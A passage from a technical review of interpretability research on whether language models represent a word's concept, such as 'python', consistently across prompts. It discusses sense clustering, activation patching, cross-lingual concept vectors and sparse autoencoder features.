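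The test applies a centroid computed from some texts to an occurrence in another text, so it bears directly on separate prompts. The results show that occurrences of one sense tend to lie in the same region. The gain over guessing is modest, partly because some of the distinctions are fine. For example, one is between "went" as in going to London and "went" as in "He went prone on his stomach". The snake and the programming language should be much easier to tell apart.

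Coenen and colleagues also found that much of the sense information can be kept in fewer numbers. They trained a matrix to compress the vectors and bring occurrences with the same sense closer together. Accuracy hardly changed when the matrix produced 128 numbers instead of 768 (71.2 percent against 71.3). This fits the idea that sense occupies a small part of the activation, but a random matrix with 128 outputs still reached 69.6 percent, which weakens the evidence for a special region devoted to senses. In further experiments, they joined sentences that used a word in different senses, and this shifted the word's vectors.

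*Perturbation* (2026) also found that senses form groups. It tested five language models on 20 ambiguous words, with 100 sentences per word divided equally among the senses. Comparing activations revealed distinct senses, as did replacing the word with the made-up token "glam" and tracking the effect on what the model learns. In three of the five models, the replacement method separated the senses better than even the best layer's activations did.

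How clearly the groups separate also depends on the sentences. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) compares short sentences in which the ambiguous word always comes second, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", with longer sentences from news and Wikipedia. In the short sentences, BERT's vectors for different senses moved apart in the upper layers, as Ethayarajh's results would suggest. In the long ones, the vectors did not follow that pattern, and classifiers trained to recognize the sense did badly. The long-sentence data had problems, including very few examples of some senses, but Vijayakumar and colleagues reasonably warn against generalizing from one type of sentence. The senses in the short sentences can also be told apart only because BERT, unlike a decoder-only model,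 can use the words after "newspaper".

### Apart in the middle, closer at the end

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, August 2026) is the most detailed study of ambiguous words in decoder-only models. It followed such words layer by layer through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The study did not include "python", but it included two groups of similar words. One group was homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, such as "bank", and the other was words whose meaning has drifted, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. Depending on the model, 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 drifted pairs passed the checks for this part of the study.

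Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's activations in the two sentences. The table lists typical distances for homonyms, and its row for reordered sentences is a control described below.

| Comparison | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two senses (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, two senses (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
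| Llama-3.2-3B, two senses (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences (median) | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

In all three models, the distance was greatest in the middle layers and then narrowed. The pattern was nearly the same for drifted words. In Qwen, the distance rose again in the last layer.

The predictions did not come back together. Scott and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to the activation at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which next token the model would favour if it stopped there. They then compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

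D(P, Q) = sum over all tokens of P · log(P/Q)

This is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. In GPT-2, it rose from an average of 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. It also peaked in the late layers in the other two models. The predictions therefore differed most in the late layers, where the vectors had already moved closer together again.

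Differences in sentence structure might have caused some of the distance between senses. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured how far a word's vector moves in Llama when the sentence is reordered, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In every group of layers, those distances were less than half of those between senses.

This rules out word order as the whole explanation, but not the more important possibility that the change of subject matters. The reordered sentences contain almost the same words, while the sentences for two senses are usually about different things. A fair comparison would use two sentences about unrelated events in which the word keeps its sense, such as "My pet python" and "The zoo's python". Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.55 in Llama's middle layers is due to the change of sense and how much to the change of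 subject.

The causal mask is also a problem, because it prevents a word's activations from reflecting the text after it. One sentence for "bank" begins "The bank of the river", so the clue comes after the word. Scott and colleagues also list the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" as used in all three models. The two texts are identical up to and including "pen", so the vectors there are identical too. Pairs like these can only lower the average distance.

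The rise and partial fall are probably real, although Scott and colleagues chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves, and did not correct for anisotropy. They cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that did correct for it and found a similar fall in the late layers of Llama and Qwen models.

### How can similar vectors lead to different predictions?

Suppose the final matrix in the invented example has a row (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) for the next token "hissed" and a row (0, 0, 0, 2, 0) for "crashed". The model's score for each token is the dot product of its row with the activation. The scores for "hissed" and "crashed" are 4 and 0 with the snake vector (6, 3, 2, 0, 0), and 0 and 4 with the code vector (6, 3, 0, 2, 0). If these were the only two possible tokens, softmax would give "hissed" a probability of 98 percent in the snake prompt and 2 percent in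 the code prompt, even though the cosine between the vectors is 0.92.

If the common entry rises from 6 to 60 in both vectors, the cosine climbs to 0.999, but the probabilities don't change because the two rows contain a zero in that place. If the common entry grows from one layer to the next while the snake and code entries grow a little, the vectors become more alike by cosine while the predictions move further apart. Rogue dimensions in GPT-2 dominate the cosine in this way and hardly affect the output. It is unknown whether such dimensions account for the late convergence in Scott and colleagues' data, because nobody has repeated the measurement with standardized vectors.

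### Swapping the vectors

Scott and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the remaining differences matter. They needed sentences with the word at the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They copied the activation at "bank" from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the activation.

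| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The figures are for homonyms, and the ranges cover swaps in both directions. Scott and colleagues also measured how far the patched predictions were from the original predictions and from the other sentence's predictions, then divided the first distance by the second. In GPT-2, this ratio was about 0.1 for early swaps, 22 to 25 for middle ones, and 820 or more for late ones.

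The late swaps are the least informative, even though their overlap of near 95 percent looks the most impressive. After the last attention block, a change at "bank" cannot affect any other position, so this overlap makes sense only if the predictions are taken at "bank" itself. The final matrix receives only the copied vector there, so a swap in the last layer must reproduce the other sentence's predictions.

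Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. About three quarters of the top predictions in GPT-2 and Llama follow the copied vector, even though the remaining layers can still draw on the original "steep" or "local" and could restore the original sense. So by the middle of the network, the vector at "bank" already contains most of the information that determines the next word. An early swap has little effect because the model has not yet added the context to that vector.

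All these swaps were between different senses of a word. They show that the vector matters, but they don't show whether the vectors from two prompts that use the word in the same sense are interchangeable.

In a last experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much of the later separation between senses disappeared. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between the vectors, while zeroing a late layer removed about 5 to 11 percent. Llama lost at most about 14 percent of the distance whichever layer was zeroed, yet it lost 95 to 100 percent of the difference in predictions. Scott and colleagues found no clear architectural reason for this. Zeroing the residual stream removes the word itself as well as its sense, so these figures show mainly that models differ in which layers they depend on.

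### A cleaner test

A design from September 2026 would supply the missing comparison between uses of a word in the same sense. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects many occurrences of one written word, called a bridge form, from Wikipedia articles in different subject areas. One example is "current", which appears in articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. The subject area serves as a rough label for the sense, so nobody has to annotate the sentences by hand.

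For each occurrence, the software computes two averages in every layer: a, the cosine distance to other occurrences from the same subject, and b, the distance to occurrences from another subject. It combines them in a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means that the subjects form tight and separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. If the distance between senses is 0.55, as in Llama's middle layers, and occurrences of the same sense are typically 0.50 apart, the score is only 0.09, and a change of sense adds little to the variation within a sense. If occurrences of the same sense are typically 0.20 apart, the score is 0.64. The measurements by Scott and colleagues are compatible with either score.

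The embedding layer provides a check. The score there should be about zero, because no context has come in yet and every occurrence starts from the same row of the embedding table. Any separation in later layers must therefore come from the context. The software compares two subjects at a time because, with three in one pool, each point would be scored against only the nearest other group.

The manual contains no findings, by design. Marques and colleagues note that the software does not test for statistical significance or require a minimum number of occurrences, and that an article on one subject may use the word in an unexpected sense.

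Capitalization would make "python" difficult to use as a bridge form, even though it appears in separate sets of articles about snakes and programming. Wikipedia capitalizes the name of the language but usually not the snake. The software's search ignores case, but many tokenizers do not, so the two groups could start from different embedding rows and fail the check in the embedding layer. Converting everything to lower case would solve this but produce unnatural text, which is why Houghton and colleagues decided against it in their own study.

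The other difficulty is that the software keeps only the first occurrence of the word in each article's introduction, and encyclopedia articles tend to open with the name of their subject. In a decoder-only model, a "Python" at the start of a text has no context. The experiment would have to use later occurrences, after the text has made clear which python it is about.

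## Can the concept from one prompt be used in another?

The swaps by Scott and colleagues did not test whether a concept from one prompt still works in another. The closest experiments use translation, because a translation prompt makes the model express the same concept with a different word.

### How a swap works

Activation patching needs two prompts, a source that supplies an activation and a target that receives it. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the source is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target has "actor" in place of "linguist". Left alone, the model should complete the first with "linguist" and the second with "actor". The researcher then takes three steps:

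1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at position i′ after layer j.
2. Run it on the target prompt and, after layer j, overwrite the activation at position i with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now predicts "linguist".

In symbols, the second step is

h(target, position i, layer j) ← h(source, position i′, layer j)

The right position for the swap depends on the layer. In early layers it is the noun itself, but by the late layers attention has moved the noun's information to the last token of the prompt, so the swap has to happen there. A late swap at "actor" therefore fails even if the new vector is good. An early swap succeeds too easily. Before the first layer, the vector at "linguist" is only a row of the embedding table, so copying it is the same as replacing the word in the prompt.

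Success in the middle layers is more interesting because it shows that the remaining layers can use a vector from another context. But it does not show which part of the vector mattered, since the vector also contains information about the language, the prompt's format and the likely next token.

A failed swap does not prove that the two prompts have separate concepts. Even if the later layers do not restore the original answer, the two contexts may keep the same information in slightly different places. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of shift in how models track which entity stands in which relation. The relevant region of activation space moved between contexts, so a readout fitted in one context worked unevenly in others. Adding one learned vector, the average difference between the two contexts, improved the fit. A direct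 swap between such contexts could fail even though both arrange the information in the same way.

### Books and lemons

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, has one representation of a book or a separate one for each language. Each prompt gave five examples of single-word translations and then a word to translate. A typical source prompt had the model translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and its target prompt had it translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The concept, the input language and the output language all differed, so the model's answer would show which of them the patch had carried over.

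The first experiment copied the activation at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the swap | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| about 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied vector already made the model answer in Italian, but it did not yet contain the concept "book". The model still got the concept "lemon" from the rest of the target prompt.

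This order is compatible with two accounts. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might have separate German and French representations of "book" and a translation route for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the word being translated and replaced its activation in layer j and every later layer. When j was 15 or lower, the model answered with "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

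They then replaced the single activation with an average over source prompts that translated the same concept between five different pairs of languages. If an activation is roughly a concept part plus a language part, the average is

average activation = concept part + average of the language parts

Averaging across languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, while averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Averaging across languages preserves the concept because it is the same in every term. If each language had its own version of "book", the average would mix those versions into something the model could not translate. The experiment does not prove that activations literally add up in this way, but it is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language. The improvement also appeared in several other models, including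 Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The averaged activation also worked in a different kind of task. When Dumas and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model defined the source concept about as well as when it was given the word directly. Activations from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well.

These experiments all used simple concepts, mostly things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

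### What did the swap carry over?

Later studies have repeated the experiment with more words and better controls. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied it to 398 concepts in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, using 26 snapshots from different points in its training. For most pairs of languages, the model translated an averaged activation at least as well as it translated the word itself. This was already true early in training, so the model does not seem to build separate concepts for each language first and merge them later.

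Körner and colleagues also read the answers and found that some of the apparent gains were not better translations, because the swap had only changed which sense of an ambiguous word the model chose. For example, the French "femme" means both "woman" and "wife". The unpatched model translated it as "woman", which the automatic scoring marked as an error because the dataset expected "wife". An average that includes languages with a separate word for "wife" could lead the model to choose that sense. This weakens the case that averaging gives a cleaner version of a concept, but it also suggests that a swap can transfer a particular sense of an ambiguous word such as "python".

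A vector copied from one prompt to another contains more than the concept. Qian and Scherrer (2026) addressed this in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose texts that a model handled well in one language setting and badly in another, and copied the activation at the last token from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they copied in the activation from a good run on a different text, and the average activation over all good runs. All three contain whatever good runs have in common, but only the activation from the same text contains that text's content.

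In the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, when the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language, swapping the activation at layer 16 switched most answers to English and greatly improved their match with the English reference translation. But an activation from the wrong text worked just as well as one from the matching text. Without that control, the effect might have looked like the transfer of a concept.

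The content became transferable one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about short passages, swapping in the matching activation gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. The controls stayed at 24 to 26 percent, about chance for four options. This is clear evidence that the swap transferred something specific to the question, but it may have been only the letter of the answer. The translation test is harder to explain that way, because its answer is a whole sentence. When both runs translated into English, the matching activation at layer 17 improved the result slightly, and an activation from the wrong text made it worse.

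The final choice among languages other than English came only around layer 24. Two other models went through the same three stages. Dumas and colleagues also found that the output language came before the concept, but they note that a 2025 study by Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts. The order may therefore depend on the task.

### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that stay the same

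A swap tests how a vector affects the model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that the vectors responsible for an answer are largely separate from the model's stable representation of the concept. Their concepts were relations between words, such as "antonym" and "category", which the model had to infer from examples in the prompt. They presented seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, for a total of 1,050 prompts for each of four models.

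They scored every attention head in two ways. The first score came from patching. They spoiled the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" instead of "hot" with "cold", and then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts:

effect of a head = P(correct answer with the inserted output) − P(correct answer without it)

The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is called a function vector, an idea from Todd and colleagues (2024). The second score, which did not use the answers, measured whether a head's outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations, regardless of the prompts' format. Summing the outputs of the heads that scored highest on this measure gives a concept vector.

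The two scores picked out different heads, with at most one head shared between their top ten lists in each of the four models. Function vectors for the same relation had a cosine similarity close to zero between open questions and multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still differed somewhat by format.

To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation. For "salty", the model assigned a probability of 49 percent to the beginning of the French word and only 2 percent to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

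| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", which begins "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation. When taken from French prompts, it produced a French antonym, and when taken from multiple-choice prompts, it produced the bracket in front of an answer letter. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time. This example is a single word, but the averages show the same trade-off. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that weakened less when the formats differed.

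*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same team, tested both kinds of vector on prompts that contained no examples of the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, adding a function vector produced the right answer 58 percent of the time, while adding a concept vector did so only 2 percent of the time. A concept vector seems to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt rather than introduce it.

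### Why does the stable part do so little?

Part of the answer is that the next token depends on the prompt's format. For the opposite of "salty", the right token might be "sweet", "sucré" or the letter B. A vector that is identical in all three cases cannot by itself select the right one, so the model must also use information about the format before it produces the output. Heads that act directly on the answer are likely to contain that information, and patching is good at finding such heads.

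This doesn't explain everything, because the spoiled prompts still showed the format. An invariant "antonym" vector could have supplied the missing relation, with the prompt supplying the rest. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not. The concept heads may detect the relation while other heads carry it out, or they may belong to a backup mechanism that the model normally does not need. Patching one head at a time can easily miss a backup, since the main mechanism still determines the answer.

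Inserting head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open questions in English also raised the probability of the correct answer, by up to 0.23. The most effective heads were again mostly function-vector heads. Yet function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal, so vectors can be at least partly interchangeable without being close. Swaps in the other direction, into multiple-choice prompts, had almost no effect.

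The earlier paper's negative result for "previous" and "next" was clear. The best head scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as "antonym", on a scale where 1 means that a head's outputs group perfectly by relation. The model still got 98 percent right when asked for the next item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday, and 62 percent when asked which word or letter came after a star in a jumbled row.

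The paper connects the lack of a common representation with a failure to generalize. On letter puzzles that required the idea of "next", the model scored 35 percent with the normal alphabet and zero when ten letters had changed places. This result fits memorized lists better than a general concept. But the tasks differed in more than presentation, since recalling that Tuesday follows Monday and finding the word beside a star need different computations. The method could also detect only linear representations, so the model may have a concept of "next" in a form the method missed.

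### What stays the same in a paraphrase?

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, looked for the stable part of an activation without choosing any concept in advance. They used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". For each sentence they averaged the activations over all tokens, and for each pair they subtracted one average from the other to get a difference d. They then asked how much paraphrases disagree along a given direction w:

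disagreement(w) = average of (w · d)² over all pairs

Suppose two paraphrases have the activations (2, 7, 1) and (2, 3, 1.5). The squared differences are 0, 16 and 0.25, so the first entry is stable and the second depends heavily on the wording. Grant and Wang kept the 20 directions with the least disagreement as the content-stable subspace and the 20 with the most as the context-dependent one. They present the method using sheaf theory, which studies how local pieces fit together into a whole, but prove that for a single layer it reduces to this calculation.

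An entry that equals 2 for every sentence has no disagreement, but it can't help distinguish one sentence from another. Grant and Wang therefore tested whether the stable directions could match a new paraphrase to the right fact among others of the same type. Averaged over eight models, the 20 stable directions got 81.6 percent right, compared with 64.5 percent for the whole activation and 51.2 percent for 20 random directions. Discarding nearly all of the activation improved the matching because most of the discarded information concerned wording. The gain ranged from 42 points in GPT-2 to 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B.

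Removing the context-dependent directions did far more damage than removing random ones. Mistral-7B normally completed 47 percent of the test facts correctly. It completed none correctly without the context-dependent directions, while removing random directions of comparable size did not change its accuracy. In eight of nine models, removing the stable directions typically changed next-token predictions less than removing random ones did.

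This resembles the split between concept vectors and function vectors, but there may be a simpler explanation. Activations probably often vary little along the directions where paraphrases hardly differ, so removing those directions has little effect. Grant and Wang tried to allow for size in another test, which set individual entries of the vector to zero. The context-dependent entries still had 5.6 to 26.5 times the effect of the controls, but the controls had only 13 to 53 percent as much total variability, so size explains part of that ratio too.

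The stable directions also depended on the kind of text. When Grant and Wang learned them from news sentences, online questions or deliberately tricky paraphrases, accuracy on the facts fell to between 56 and 60 percent, below the 64.5 percent for the unprocessed activation. The subspace therefore looks more like what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a dataset-level structure than a global one. Results were more favourable in a small test with 100 pairs of English and French sentences, where the stable directions could be used to find the right translation 76 to 78 percent of the time.

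The biggest limitation for the question of shared concepts is that paraphrases have almost everything in common. Both sentences about the Eiffel Tower contain its name, so a direction that tracks the name would pass the test without representing anything more general about the tower. "My pet python sheds its skin" and "The zoo's python ate a rat" share one concept but differ in nearly everything else, and the method was not designed to isolate a single shared concept. Averaging over all tokens also blends the activation at "python" with those at neighbouring tokens.

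### What does this mean for "python"?

The translation experiments make it likely that a model can use a snake vector from one prompt in another. If a vector for "book" from a German prompt can produce a Chinese answer, a vector for "python" from a prompt about a pet should work in a prompt about a zoo. But the translation prompts contain little besides lists of words, so the vector at "book" contains hardly any information about context. The vector at "python" in "My pet python" also contains information about pets, which might interfere in a sentence about something else.

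The definition prompts of Dumas and colleagues could be used for a direct test, which none of the studies discussed here ran. One could average the activation at "python" over several ordinary sentences about the snake, insert the average in place of "lemon" in a prompt that asks for a definition, and see whether the model defines a snake. With sentences about the programming language, where the clue comes before the word, the model should define the language instead. Following Qian and Scherrer, one would also insert activations from unrelated sentences to check that the definition depends on the concept.

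The results on function vectors suggest that the format of the two prompts will also matter. An open question about pythons and a multiple-choice quiz might both activate the same snake representation, while quite different vectors determine the answers. A swap between the prompts could then succeed at the word "python" but fail at the last token.

*Perturbation* comes closest to making the missing comparison between sentences that use a word in the same sense. The method trains a model to expect "glam" in place of "duck" in "A duck quacks", then checks whether "glam" has also become more likely in "The duck led her ducklings" and in sentences where "duck" means a food or an action. The resulting groups of senses suggest that this learning carries over more to the same sense than to others. But the method changes the model's weights, so it shows which uses of a word the model learns about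 together and does not test whether their activations are interchangeable.

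## Does one direction or feature stand for the concept in every prompt?

Activation patching moves a whole vector from one prompt to another, including whatever the vector holds besides the concept. But a model with a global concept of the snake might represent it in the same part of the vector in every prompt. To find such parts, researchers either train an algorithm to extract a long list of candidates from millions of activations, or choose a concept and use labelled examples to find its direction.

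Both approaches usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea behind the fixed vector φ in the snake score. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe it as a claim about what activations are made of:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one concept and is the same in every text. Each f is the strength of that concept at one place in a text, so it varies.

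A model seems to need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) therefore adds the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the directions representing concepts are only almost at right angles. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of such directions, and they interfere little when few concepts are present at once.

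### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover both the directions and the strengths. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the autoencoder to take each activation apart and rebuild it. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature i on its list from the activation h:

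fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

rebuilt h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the w, c, d and b to make this loss small:

loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ · (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them off, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. (Some newer versions simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.)

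Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and together they left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The penalty also influences which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose that "Python" has the direction (1, 0), "web development" has (0, 1), and a text about Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, produces the activation (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this activation exactly from 3 units of Python and 4 of web development, at a penalty of 7λ. If the list also has a Django feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), 5 units of it produce the same vector at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors learning a separate feature for a common combination. Once the list includes a Django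 feature, the general Python feature can stay off in a text about Django, even though the text is also about Python.

After training, the list of features is fixed. The encoder receives one activation at a time, without the text it came from, and each feature contributes the same direction whenever it is active. The method therefore assumes that a feature means the same thing in every conversation, and researchers have to check whether that is true.

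### Features for Python

Neuronpedia, a website with a dashboard for each feature of many autoencoders, lists a feature in layer 9 of GPT-2 small that looks like a concept of the Python programming language. Two OpenAI models labelled the feature based on tokens and its strength at each one. One label is "references to the programming language Python", and the other means the same. The next tokens that the feature's direction favours most include " interpreter", " pip", " Flask" and " Django". The feature is on at 0.061 percent of tokens, which would be about 1,900 tokens in the dashboard's sample of 24,576 short web passages.

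This is good evidence for a common direction. The same vector is active in many otherwise unrelated passages, and the labels suggest that these passages have Python in common.

It is harder to tell whether a Python feature activates only when the word "Python" appears. Neuronpedia lists "ic", "ista", "Anywhere" and "27" among the tokens that a Python feature in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B makes more likely. These can follow "Python", as in "Pythonic" or "PythonAnywhere" (a hosting service), so this feature probably activates mainly at the word itself. According to Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B instead raises the probability of " Python", " python", "PYTHON" and "PyObject", so a single direction covers several forms of the name that the tokenizer treats as separate tokens. That would be useful in a text about Python just before the name appears. But these lists show a feature's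 effect on the output and only hint at what activates it. A direct test would run "First run pip install numpy", which implies Python without naming it, through the model and measure the feature's activation at each token.

The dashboards also don't settle whether the feature stays inactive for the snake. Most uses of "python" in web text refer to the programming language, so a feature that also responded to the occasional snake could easily get the same label. Both models also have snake features. Neuronpedia lists one for layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which favours "bite" and "Snake", and another for layer 23 of Llama. It also lists a feature for the comedy group Monty Python in layer 5 of GPT-2. These GPT-2 features come from different layers, and the snake feature also comes from a different autoencoder, so they don't show which features are active at "python" in "My pet python" or whether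 GPT-2 keeps the three meanings separate.

The labels can also be unreliable. One GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, one about Python code for Django and the other about full stops and colons. Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 17 of Llama as programming, "particularly in Python", but its top tokens include " intern", " Nan" and " orient".

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between a feature's specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature activates) and its sensitivity (whether the feature activates when the concept is present). They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the description. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature even activated for pictures of the bridge, though they trained the autoencoder only on text. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity. Sensitivity matters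 just as much for a global concept, because a feature that activates only for Python but misses half the texts about Python does not stand for the concept in every prompt.

### Do two senses of a word turn on different features?

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested other ambiguous words in GPT-2 small in nearly the way one would need to test "python". They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense and half with different senses, and checked whether the same feature was most active on the word in both sentences. Ideally, one feature would be most active on "space" when it means a gap or open area, as in a space in the jungle or between someone's teeth, and a different feature when it means outer space, as in a sentence about astronauts.

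From about the sixth layer on, different senses of a word more often had different strongest features. This alone is weak evidence that the features distinguish senses, because an autoencoder whose features activated at random would almost always give two sentences different strongest features. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed this with a random autoencoder, and they recommend measures that also count how often the same sense gets the same feature.

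Minegishi and colleagues also looked at the tokens these features make more likely. For the outer space feature, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the feature for the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The result for "ball", meaning a formal dance, is less convincing. The top tokens included "oons", "istics" and "park". The researchers take "park" to fit a social gathering, but it seems more likely that the three tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". In that case, the strongest feature represents the written word "ball" rather than the dance. The same could happen with "python" for the snake, which is the rarer sense in web text.

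### Why do translations share more features in longer texts?

Translations make it possible to compare features across texts that share their content but hardly any words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) report a preliminary study by Jermyn and Gurnee, who compared the features that are on in an English text with those that are on in its French translation. They measured the overlap as

overlap = number of features on in both / number of features on in at least one

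If each text has 100 active features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The overlap was greater for longer texts. This could be an artifact, for example if features that track position in the text activate regardless of its topic, or the model could be building a fuller representation as it processes more text. To distinguish these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of matching paragraphs with each other, then the last sentences. Sentences are about equally long throughout a paragraph, so an artifact of length should affect both comparisons equally. But the last sentences usually overlapped more. For unrelated English and French texts, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones.

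So the extra overlap depends on shared content, as the second explanation predicts. The model processes the last sentence of a paragraph in the context of everything before it, and features for the topic can stay active even when that sentence doesn't mention it. A six-word prompt about a python gives the model much less context than a page about pythons, and two short prompts may share fewer features for that reason alone. However, the study compared whole sentences and did not isolate any single concept.

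How much two languages share also depends on the model. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped activations into clusters without assuming that concepts are directions. They found the most sharing between English and Mandarin in Qwen models, less in Llama and none in GPT-2.

### Different training runs, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. Different runs ought to find the same features if those features were the model's own units, so Paulo and Belrose regard them as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

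Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features reappeared more consistently across runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The two studies used different models and very different numbers of features, so the gap between 30 and 75 percent has no single explanation.

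The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did only modest damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. The unstable features' labels mentioned substrings in 39 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings. A feature for a programming language seems more like the stable ones in this respect, but GPT-2's Python feature is active on only 0.061 percent of tokens, compared with averages of 0.44 percent for stable features and 0.18 percent for unstable ones. The Python feature comes from a different autoencoder and layer, so finding out whether it is stable would require retraining that autoencoder.

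The individual unstable features did not reappear in other runs, but together they occupied much the same region of the space every time. Each autoencoder seems to divide that region into features differently.

A longer list can also replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Neuronpedia has a set of GPT-2 autoencoders made to study this, and one of them contains a feature for web development code that uses Django. A text about Django and a text about numpy might then have no Python feature in common, as in the example with the penalty. The underlying vectors could still be related. The invented directions for Python and Django have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but a list of active features would not show this.

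### Concepts that lie on a curve

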